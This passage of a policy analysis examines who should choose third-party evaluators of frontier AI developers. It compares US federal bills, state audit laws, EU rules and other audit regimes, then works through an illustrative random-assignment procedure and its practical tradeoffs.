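Trahan has since begun to rewrite it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. Her version would add audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, and any bill that hasn't passed by then must be reintroduced.

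The rewrite could affect whether states can try independent assignment of auditors. As introduced, the bill would bar states from placing new obligations on developers in third-party auditing and verification, so a state probably couldn't try out a public board that assigned auditors. An outline Trahan released on November 19 would let more protective state laws survive, but Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported ten days later that she had not published the full text.

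Developers have become more willing to accept compulsory evaluation. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI backed parts of the FRONTIER Act in September, the first time it had supported a federal requirement for outside assessment. Anthropic has privately shared its own draft bill with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that the bill would have evaluators registered with the Commerce Department regularly review each large developer, and would override some state laws on outside evaluation. Registration could keep out unqualified evaluators, but by itself it wouldn't stop a developer from choosing the registered evaluator it liked best.

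Some of the developers' critics also leave open who should choose the auditors. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation published a letter from a coalition of advocacy groups to the Senate's leaders. The letter (ARI, 2026) calls for binding safety standards set by the government and says audits must be "both mandatory and conducted independently", but it doesn't say who should appoint the auditors.

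### The rival call for government review

Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, wants the government to examine powerful AI models itself. He argues that outside testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the American AI Security Act, which he introduced with Republican Mike Lawler on November 10.

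Developers would have to give the NSA access to a model, and information about its training, safety tests and planned release, before releasing it or after changing it substantially. The agency would look for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, and the developer would generally have to follow its recommendations before release.

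This would be the simplest form of independent assignment, because the developer would have no choice of evaluator. Thirty calendar days contain about 21 working days, just over the 20 that the AEF-1 standard says an independent evaluation often needs. But if the NSA missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. A government that didn't want to delay American models could weaken the law by understaffing the reviews.

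The NSA's review would also be narrower than an IVO's. It would happen around a model's release, while much of the danger from AI agents may arise when a developer uses them internally. It would not check whether the developer had kept its safety promises. The two bills could work together, with the NSA testing for weapons-related abilities and IVOs assessing developers' protections, but developers would still choose their IVOs.

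President Trump's administration has preferred voluntary testing. His executive order of June 2 created a framework under which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order says it doesn't authorize mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

The White House accord of September 29 is also voluntary and has no legal force. Trump and the heads of six companies signed it, and it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* lists it among the administration's voluntary, industry-led safeguards. Public accounts of the accord leave unclear who would choose or pay the auditor, what the auditor could publish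 and what would happen after a bad report. OpenAI has already linked its November agreements with evaluators to the accord, although it chose those evaluators itself.

### What the states have passed

Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of frontier AI, according to ML Strategies, a consulting firm. The law also sets rules on auditors' access, record-keeping and publishing results, as Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* explains. But the developer still commissions the audit, which mainly examines the developer's own safety framework.

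California's AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and bars anyone who isn't on it from offering or carrying out an AI audit. SB 813 also passed, despite a July report that it had failed. Transparency Coalition reports that it requires the state's Government Operations Agency to convene working groups to develop standards and procedures for independent verification organizations (IVOs). Neither measure seems to require a frontier developer to get an audit. They could still make a later requirement more effective, because a regulator has some power over auditors it can remove from a register.

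Virginia's HB 797 only orders a study, in which a legislative commission will recommend how the state could license IVOs. Lawmakers may consider a bill in early 2027. Connecticut has planned an IVO pilot, but Tam describes the state's approach to frontier developers as narrower than the others', focused on internal risk reporting and whistleblower protection.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, doesn't require outside assessment. Developers must describe how they use third parties, but Josephine Schwab points out in *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* that they can satisfy the law with a superficial evaluator as easily as with a careful one. She also thinks the law rewards developers that promise little, because it penalizes those that break their own safety frameworks.

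Schwab wants an independent body to accredit assessors, and would let developers choose their own assessors only during a transition of perhaps 18 months. Besides checking compliance, assessors would repeat developers' capability tests, try to break their safeguards and judge whether their frameworks are adequate. Accreditation would improve the pool of assessors, but she doesn't explain who would assign them after the transition. If developers could still pick from the accredited list, much of the pressure she describes would remain.

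Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, said at a panel in December that lawmakers there were discussing whether to make audits compulsory and how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies select and pay their auditors. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that they also wanted to avoid expanding government. That may rule out a large public evaluator, but a small office that drew auditors' names from a register would need few staff.

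On the same panel, Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, said lawmakers first had to decide what an AI audit would measure. The group's members would benefit from delay, but his point is reasonable, since assigning auditors independently wouldn't fix a vague standard.

### Europe's mix of private choice and public power

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter commits developers of the most advanced models to have qualified outside evaluators test those models for serious risks, in addition to the developers' own tests. A developer can skip the outside testing if the model is similar to one it has already shown to be safe, or if it searched early for evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found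 nobody qualified.

The second exception is realistic in such a small field. But the developer runs the search and judges the candidates, so it could reject a strict evaluator as unqualified. Under the code, a developer that goes ahead without an outside evaluation should allow for the extra uncertainty.

Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a model itself when the developer's information isn't enough to show compliance. It can also do so to investigate serious risks, especially after a warning from the Act's panel of scientific experts. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, and it can demand access to the model, including its source code.

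When the Commission uses Article 92, the developer controls neither who evaluates the model nor whether they get access to it. Few other rules address both problems. However, the Commission doesn't have to use this power, and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority rarely uses its similar power to appoint a reviewer.

The AI Act relies partly on notified bodies to assess some high-risk AI systems, such as certain ones used in medical devices or for identifying people. Notified bodies are organizations, often private, that a national authority has approved to check products against EU rules. The provider generally chooses the notified body and pays its fee, while the authority can restrict or withdraw the body's approval. Many other high-risk systems need only the provider's own assessment.

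The AI Act makes an exception for certain biometric systems meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities. If such a system needs an outside assessment, a public supervisor does it instead of a notified body. The Act therefore requires independent assignment of assessors in one narrow area unrelated to frontier developers.

### Two laws under which companies already buy audits

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to pay for a yearly audit of whether they follow the Act. Its conflict rules are stricter than those the FRONTIER Act sets for compliance audits. An auditor can't have sold the platform other services related to the subject of the audit in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to sell it any for 12 months afterwards. It can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row, and its fee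 can't depend on the result.

The first reports came out in late 2024, and large accounting firms did much of the auditing. Some reports included negative opinions, so paying for an audit evidently doesn't guarantee a platform a clean report. But nobody seems to have repeated enough of the audits to find out what the auditors missed. Auditors could also have given a few negative opinions while being lenient on the points that would damage a platform most.

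Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required a recent bias audit of certain automated tools that employers use to choose whom to hire or promote. The employer must publish a summary of the audit, which compares how often the tool selects or favours people of different sexes and races. The city's rules bar auditors who helped to develop or use the tool, work for the employer or vendor, or have a significant financial interest in either. The law sets no pass mark, and a bad result doesn't by itself oblige the employer to stop using the tool.

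For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. The other 373 didn't necessarily break the law, because many may not have used a tool it covers. Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law applies to them, and an outsider who finds no report can't tell why.

New York City officials reviewed 32 companies and found one that was not complying, according to *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, a 2025 audit by New York State's Comptroller. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations.

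These results are about missing audits, so they don't show how honest the completed ones were. Choosing the auditors centrally wouldn't have helped with employers that never ordered an audit. The FRONTIER Act would avoid part of this problem by using computing power, revenue and spending to decide which developers it covers, and by making large developers register. There are so few large developers that a missing report would be easy to notice.

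## How evaluators could be assigned to AI developers

Most AI laws and bills leave developers to choose their own evaluators. Several proposals criticize this, but the best-known ones don't explain how anyone else would make the choice.

### What existing proposals say about the choice

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compares 13 audit systems in other fields, from nursing homes to organic food. Ten of them use third parties. In six of these, the audited company chooses and pays a private auditor, and in the other four, a regulator sends public inspectors. None of the ten has a regulator assign private auditors, so they offer AI policymakers no example of that arrangement to follow.

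The paper describes significant benefits to having a regulator or accreditation body choose AI auditors, or to paying auditors from a central fund. These are separate reforms. The paper cites the Gujarat trial as evidence for central payment, but that trial also assigned auditors at random and back-checked their work. The paper mainly recommends an audit oversight board modelled partly on the PCAOB. The board would set the scope and standards of audits and discipline auditors, but it would not assign them. It could also require auditor rotation or ban auditors from selling other services.

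Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021) describes an earlier version of the idea, in which Raji wanted a board to certify auditors and a regulator to get them access to companies' data. Reports of harm would help determine which AI systems to audit first. The auditors would be outsiders with no contract with the company, such as journalists, academics and civil society groups. The company would have no say over who audited it, but it might not be audited at all if nobody came forward.

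*Frontier AI Auditing* warns that letting companies choose their auditors has caused recurring problems in other industries, and calls for progress towards alternatives by the end of 2026. The alternatives it lists mostly concern payment, which could come from insurers, a fund run by a regulator, an industry levy or businesses that use AI. It recommends more research instead of picking one. It also proposes an oversight body that would accredit auditors and might have a second auditor repeat an audit, but it doesn't say that this body should assign auditors to developers.

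The closest to independent assignment is ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published in August 2026. It has three phases:

- The government examines every large developer itself.
- The government and one accredited IVO both examine the developer in each of five areas of risk, such as hacking and loss of control. The developer selects the IVO.
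- Two IVOs examine the developer in each area. The developer selects one and the government assigns the other.

An area of risk moves to the next phase only when the regulator certifies that the area has enough accredited IVOs. The government always does some of the examinations, and it alone judges whether a developer's safety framework is adequate. Fees pass through a fund that the regulator runs.

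Under ARI's plan, the government would assign IVOs to developers, who would have no choice in the first phase and some choice later. ARI doesn't say whether the government would assign them by lottery, by tender or at an official's discretion. An official with that discretion could pick a friendly evaluator for one developer and a hostile one for another.

### An illustrative procedure

The following example is invented. It has six developers, nine licensed evaluators and a public assignment office. The office could belong to a regulator, or to an independent clearinghouse like the one in the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), which would accredit and fund evaluators. For each developer and each field of expertise, the office does the following:

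1. It lists the licensed evaluators with expertise in the field.
2. It removes those with a conflict of interest, and the one that evaluated the developer last time.
3. It draws one of the remaining evaluators at random, in public.
4. It appoints that evaluator for a single three-year term, at a fee based on the measured cost of the work. The developer pays the office, and the office pays the evaluator.
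5. After each report, it picks a fifth of the tests at random, and someone else repeats them on a saved copy of the same model.

The table follows one developer through the first two steps. Some evaluators work in more than one field.

| Evaluators remaining | Biology | Hacking | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Qualified in the field | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| No other business with the developer | 3 | 3 | 4 |
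| No senior staff who recently worked there or own its shares | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Didn't evaluate the developer last time | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Even with nine evaluators for six developers, reasonable exclusions leave too few for a random draw in biology and hacking, and only two to draw from for loss of control.

Assignment would still have some benefit if there were only one candidate. The developer couldn't shop for a lenient evaluator, and the evaluator couldn't lose its next appointment by writing a harsh report. But the assignment would be predictable, so a developer would have time to win over its next evaluator, for example by hinting at future jobs. Nobody in the field could repeat the tests without a conflict of interest, so government staff would have to do it.

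Developers could also use the conflict rules to veto strict evaluators. A developer could offer a strict evaluator a small consulting contract or hire one of its senior researchers, and the office would then have to exclude that evaluator. The office could prevent such contracts by making evaluators give up all other work for frontier developers as a condition of their licence. If staff members have conflicts, it would be better to keep them off the job than to exclude their whole organization. In the example, that change would leave two candidates for biology, two for hacking and three for loss of control.

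The order of the draws matters as well. Suppose each of the three biology evaluators can take two developers, which gives exactly enough places for six. Five of the developers could be assigned to any of the three evaluators, but the sixth could be assigned to only one. If the office draws for the sixth developer last, there is a two-in-three chance that its only possible evaluator is already full. The office should therefore start with the developer that has the fewest possible evaluators.

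A larger pool would solve most of these problems. If each evaluator has a 40% chance of a conflict with any given developer, independently of the others, a field with four evaluators will have at least three without a conflict only 48% of the time, while a field with seven will have at least three about 90% of the time. The 40% is a guess, but if it is close, a proper draw needs roughly seven qualified organizations in each field, rather than nine in total.

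Money is less of an obstacle. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates, with very high uncertainty, that an evaluation lasting several months and relying on direct evidence might cost $1 million or more. At $1 million each, yearly evaluations of six developers in three fields would cost $18 million a year. Repeating a fifth of the work would bring the total to about $21.6 million, or $3.6 million per developer. METR alone has recently attracted commitments of more than three times that total.

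### The case for assigning evaluators

A client's freedom to leave matters more when an evaluator has few clients. Raji and colleagues cite research on car emissions tests, which found that owners were significantly less likely to return to a testing station that had failed their car, and that owners who could choose picked lenient inspectors. A testing station loses little income when one car owner leaves, but an evaluator with two frontier developers as clients could lose half its income if one of them left.

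Limits on income from any one client would be hard to meet. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that other professions often treat 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees as the point where a client threatens the firm's independence. An evaluator that worked equally for all six developers in the example, and for nobody else, would get about 17% of its income from each. Under assignment, an evaluator could still get half its income from one developer, but that developer couldn't threaten its independence by taking the income away.

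The honesty condition also supports assigning evaluators to developers. Under this condition, an evaluator profits from leniency when rV > qL, where r is the risk of losing the client, V is the client's value, q is the chance of exposure, and L is the loss from exposure. In AI, V is high, q is low because outsiders can't easily verify a finding based on private records, and L can't exceed what a small nonprofit has. Assignment lowers r, which is probably the quickest way for a government to make leniency unprofitable.

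Customers won't do much to correct a developer's choice of evaluator either, because, as Weil argues, much of the harm could fall on people who have no dealings with the developer.

None of this proves that developers now pick lenient evaluators. Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly invited respected ones, and METR has criticized both companies and has since worked with both again. But these developers agreed to outside evaluation before any law required it. A compulsory system would also cover developers that don't want to be evaluated, and they have the most to gain from finding a lenient evaluator. The good record so far is therefore weak evidence of how developers would choose if evaluation were required by law.

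### Staff, secrets and deadlines

The shortage of evaluators is the most serious practical objection. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* estimated that specialized evaluators and government institutes together had only a few hundred full-time staff. In *send them in*, an essay on AI policy, Leicht thinks that METR comes closest to being able to do the whole job of an embedded evaluator and investigator, and that most other organizations are far from it.

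Developers that choose their own evaluators face the same shortage, but assignment makes it worse by ruling people out. Assignment could also help end the shortage. According to an article in Fortune (2026), a legal requirement for independent verification would create a market and draw experts out of the AI companies, where most of them now work. Assigned work would be a particularly safe basis for hiring because no developer could cancel it. In the meantime, recent employees of a developer could do narrow technical tasks under a lead evaluator with no such ties, as *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests. These replies weaken the objection over several years, but they don't supply seven biology evaluators next year.

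Evaluators may need to see a model's internal workings, security plans or classified information about weapons, and developers want to decide whom to trust with these secrets. An assigned evaluator is no more likely to leak them than a chosen one if both have passed the same checks. The office could complete background checks and security clearances before an evaluator enters the draw, and could divide the most sensitive material between teams. A developer could object to a particular person on security grounds, but it would have to give reasons, and the office would decide.

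Assignment spreads developers' secrets more widely over time. In the example, each biology evaluator works with two developers at once, so after three terms, or nine years, each could have seen confidential information from all six. Developers already accept some of this risk, since METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, but rotation would make it routine, so strict rules on keeping records and moving between jobs would matter more than they do now.

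Developers release new models so often that they can't wait weeks for an office to find an evaluator. Appointing evaluators for three years would avoid this delay, because the evaluator would already have its clearances and know the developer's systems when a new model was ready. This might be quicker than negotiating a new contract each time. The evaluation itself could still be slow, since *Frontier AI Auditing* says even its most basic kind of audit would take from several weeks to a few months. But that depends on how thorough the evaluation is, whoever chooses the evaluator.

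### Cooperation and better methods

Evaluators learn a lot from staff who trust them. Leicht says existing evaluators have a rapport with safety teams, and predicts that people would stop talking in a Slack channel if experts from the NSA joined it. A developer might similarly give an assigned evaluator every document the law requires but nothing more.

But rapport can also weaken scrutiny. Raji and colleagues cite an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits, which found that auditors were more lenient at sites they had inspected before. Leicht himself worries about capture and argues that a government mandate would let evaluators become more adversarial, because they would no longer need an invitation. However, a legal right to read messages and interview staff wouldn't make engineers volunteer their vague worries. Some loss of cooperation seems likely, especially at first, and it would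 most harm evaluations that depend on informal conversation.

Assigned evaluators may also have less reason to improve their methods, since they get work without competing for it. One answer is to weight the draw by back-check results. If two evaluators are eligible and the one with better results gets two tickets instead of one, its chance of getting the job rises from 50% to 67%. Publishing the results could help even if better evaluators don't get more work. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which auditors who had been publicly recognized for accuracy tended to produce more accurate audits than others, particularly when they had conflicts of interest. However, these auditors may have been better from the start.

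With so few evaluations each year, scores would be unreliable for a long time, so the office should keep the weights modest. It could also fund new tests separately through grants or prizes. The present system would still be easy to improve on, because an evaluator can now win a developer's business by being cheap, quick or pleasant as well as by being good.

### Political control

Whoever runs the assignment office could become the new source of pressure on evaluators. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement for which risks from advanced AI are a major concern. A hostile government could use those ties to disqualify evaluators that it or its allies in the industry disliked. A different government could exclude evaluators with commercial backgrounds.

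A public draw leaves officials less discretion than picking evaluators themselves, but only if the list is fair. If officials remove one of the last two candidates, they decide the result. Before the draw, the office should therefore publish the list, the reason for each exclusion and the method of the draw, and evaluators should be able to appeal to a court.

*Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that its proposed oversight body have varied sources of funding, many board members from outside the AI and auditing industries, and shared power among several governments to appoint and remove board members. An office that assigns evaluators could adopt all three. Sharing the appointments would best protect the office from any one government's influence, but it is hard to imagine Congress letting foreign governments help choose who inspects American AI companies.

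Leicht would start with less formal arrangements, because he doubts that Congress will act in time. A White House official would phone a developer and tell it to let evaluators in. This could get evaluators into the building within days, and the developer couldn't easily refuse. But whoever made the call would choose the evaluators, with no list to pick from, no random draw and no way to appeal. This might be acceptable in an emergency, but it would be a poor permanent system.

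The risk of political control is a good reason to limit the office's powers. It is a weaker reason to let developers choose their evaluators, because a developer has a direct financial interest in every report about its own models, while an official may have no interest in most of those reports.

### Back-checks when experts disagree

Back-checks are harder to use on questions where experts can honestly disagree, such as whether a developer's protections are adequate. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which food safety inspectors who observed the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code. In a later randomized trial, training and peer review made inspections more accurate and consistent.

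The office could check facts and judgments differently. To check facts, it could repeat a hacking test, confirm that the records an evaluator quoted exist and confirm that the evaluator interviewed the people it listed. It could penalize an evaluator whose work failed these checks without good reason. For judgments, a second expert could read the same file and write an opinion, which the office would publish beside the original without penalizing either author. ARI's blueprint takes a similar approach. A marked difference between two examinations leads to a review, but an IVO risks its accreditation only if it acted in bad faith.

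Assigning evaluators to developers removes the evaluators' fear of losing a client, even without back-checks. Back-checks are still needed to catch lazy evaluators, who would otherwise collect a fixed fee for very little work. Even when nobody can check an evaluator's judgment, the office can at least check how much work the evaluator did.

### Partial forms of assignment

A government could leave developers part of the choice, or assign evaluators for only some kinds of work.

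| Form | What the developer still controls | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator's veto | Which evaluator to propose | The regulator sees only candidates the developer likes |
| Choice from a shortlist | Which listed evaluator to hire | Evaluators still gain by seeming agreeable |
| One chosen and one assigned evaluator | One of the two | It takes twice as many evaluators |
| Assignment only for audits or incident investigations | All other evaluators | Most testing stays as it is |

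A regulator's veto is easy to introduce and keeps out plainly unsuitable evaluators. To use it well, though, the regulator has to recognize a lenient evaluator in advance, and most evaluators have too short a record for that.

A shortlist leaves the developer with much of its advantage. Suppose evaluators' leniency is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the developer knows how lenient each one is. If it can choose freely among four, its choice will on average be 1.03σ more lenient than a typical evaluator. If the office randomly draws a shortlist of two and lets the developer pick, the figure is 0.56σ. If the office draws just one evaluator at random, it is zero. When a field has only one or two eligible evaluators, a veto, a shortlist and a draw all lead to much the same result, so a government with a very small pool should probably put more effort into enlarging it than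 into choosing between these methods.

The pairing in the last phase of ARI's blueprint has clearer benefits. The developer keeps an evaluator that it trusts and that knows its systems, and that evaluator has reason to be careful because the assigned one might contradict it. Egan-Jones seems to have had this effect on S&P. But if two IVOs examined each of six developers in each of five areas of risk, every round would require 60 examinations, or nearly seven for each of nine evaluators.

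The second opinion is also worth less if both evaluators tend to miss the same faults. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) warns that an auditor relying on the same AI model as the company it audits is likely to miss the same faults as the company. Two evaluators that share a model could have the same problem. If each misses a given fault 20% of the time and their misses are independent, both will miss it 4% of the time. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both will miss it 12% of the time. Evaluators already use AI agents for much of their analysis, so the office should ask which models they use before it pairs them.

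### Which evaluations to assign first

Assignment is best suited to investigations of serious incidents. The developer has more reason than usual to want a lenient report, the investigation doesn't hold up a release, and the events have usually left records that a second team can check. Incidents are also rare enough for a small pool of investigators to handle. After the Hugging Face attack, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated OpenAI. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they initially had two days on site, and six in total after OpenAI invited them back twice. They had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they described as significantly worse than human researchers'. An assigned team with a legal right to stay until it had finished could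 have brought more people and taken more time.

Compliance audits are a good next step. The auditor compares a developer's conduct with a written framework, so another auditor can check most of the work. Much of the work needs ordinary auditing skills, so there are more auditors to choose from, but big accounting and consulting firms are also the most likely to sell other services to developers. The office could start with developers that already have to commission these audits, such as those covered by the Illinois law from 2028, if the state changed who chooses the auditor.

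Standard capability tests are almost as suitable, because a second evaluator can rerun them on the same version of a model. But the value of open-ended red-teaming comes from variety, so a developer should be free to hire as many red-teamers as it likes, in addition to any that the office assigns. Tests that need classified knowledge about weapons are probably best left to government staff.

Reviews of whether a developer's protections are adequate need independence the most, because readers have to trust the reviewer's judgment. They are also the hardest to check afterward, and few people can do them well. ARI would keep this judgment with the government permanently. If a government lacks the staff, it could assign two reviewers from different organizations and publish both opinions, at least for the most powerful models.

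Embedded evaluators should probably be the last kind to be assigned. They depend on trust and take months to learn how a company works, so a bad match could waste months. Until the pool of evaluators is larger, a developer could choose its own embedded evaluator, subject to a veto, for one long term that the developer can't cut short or renew. An assigned team could visit from time to time with the same access as the embedded evaluator.
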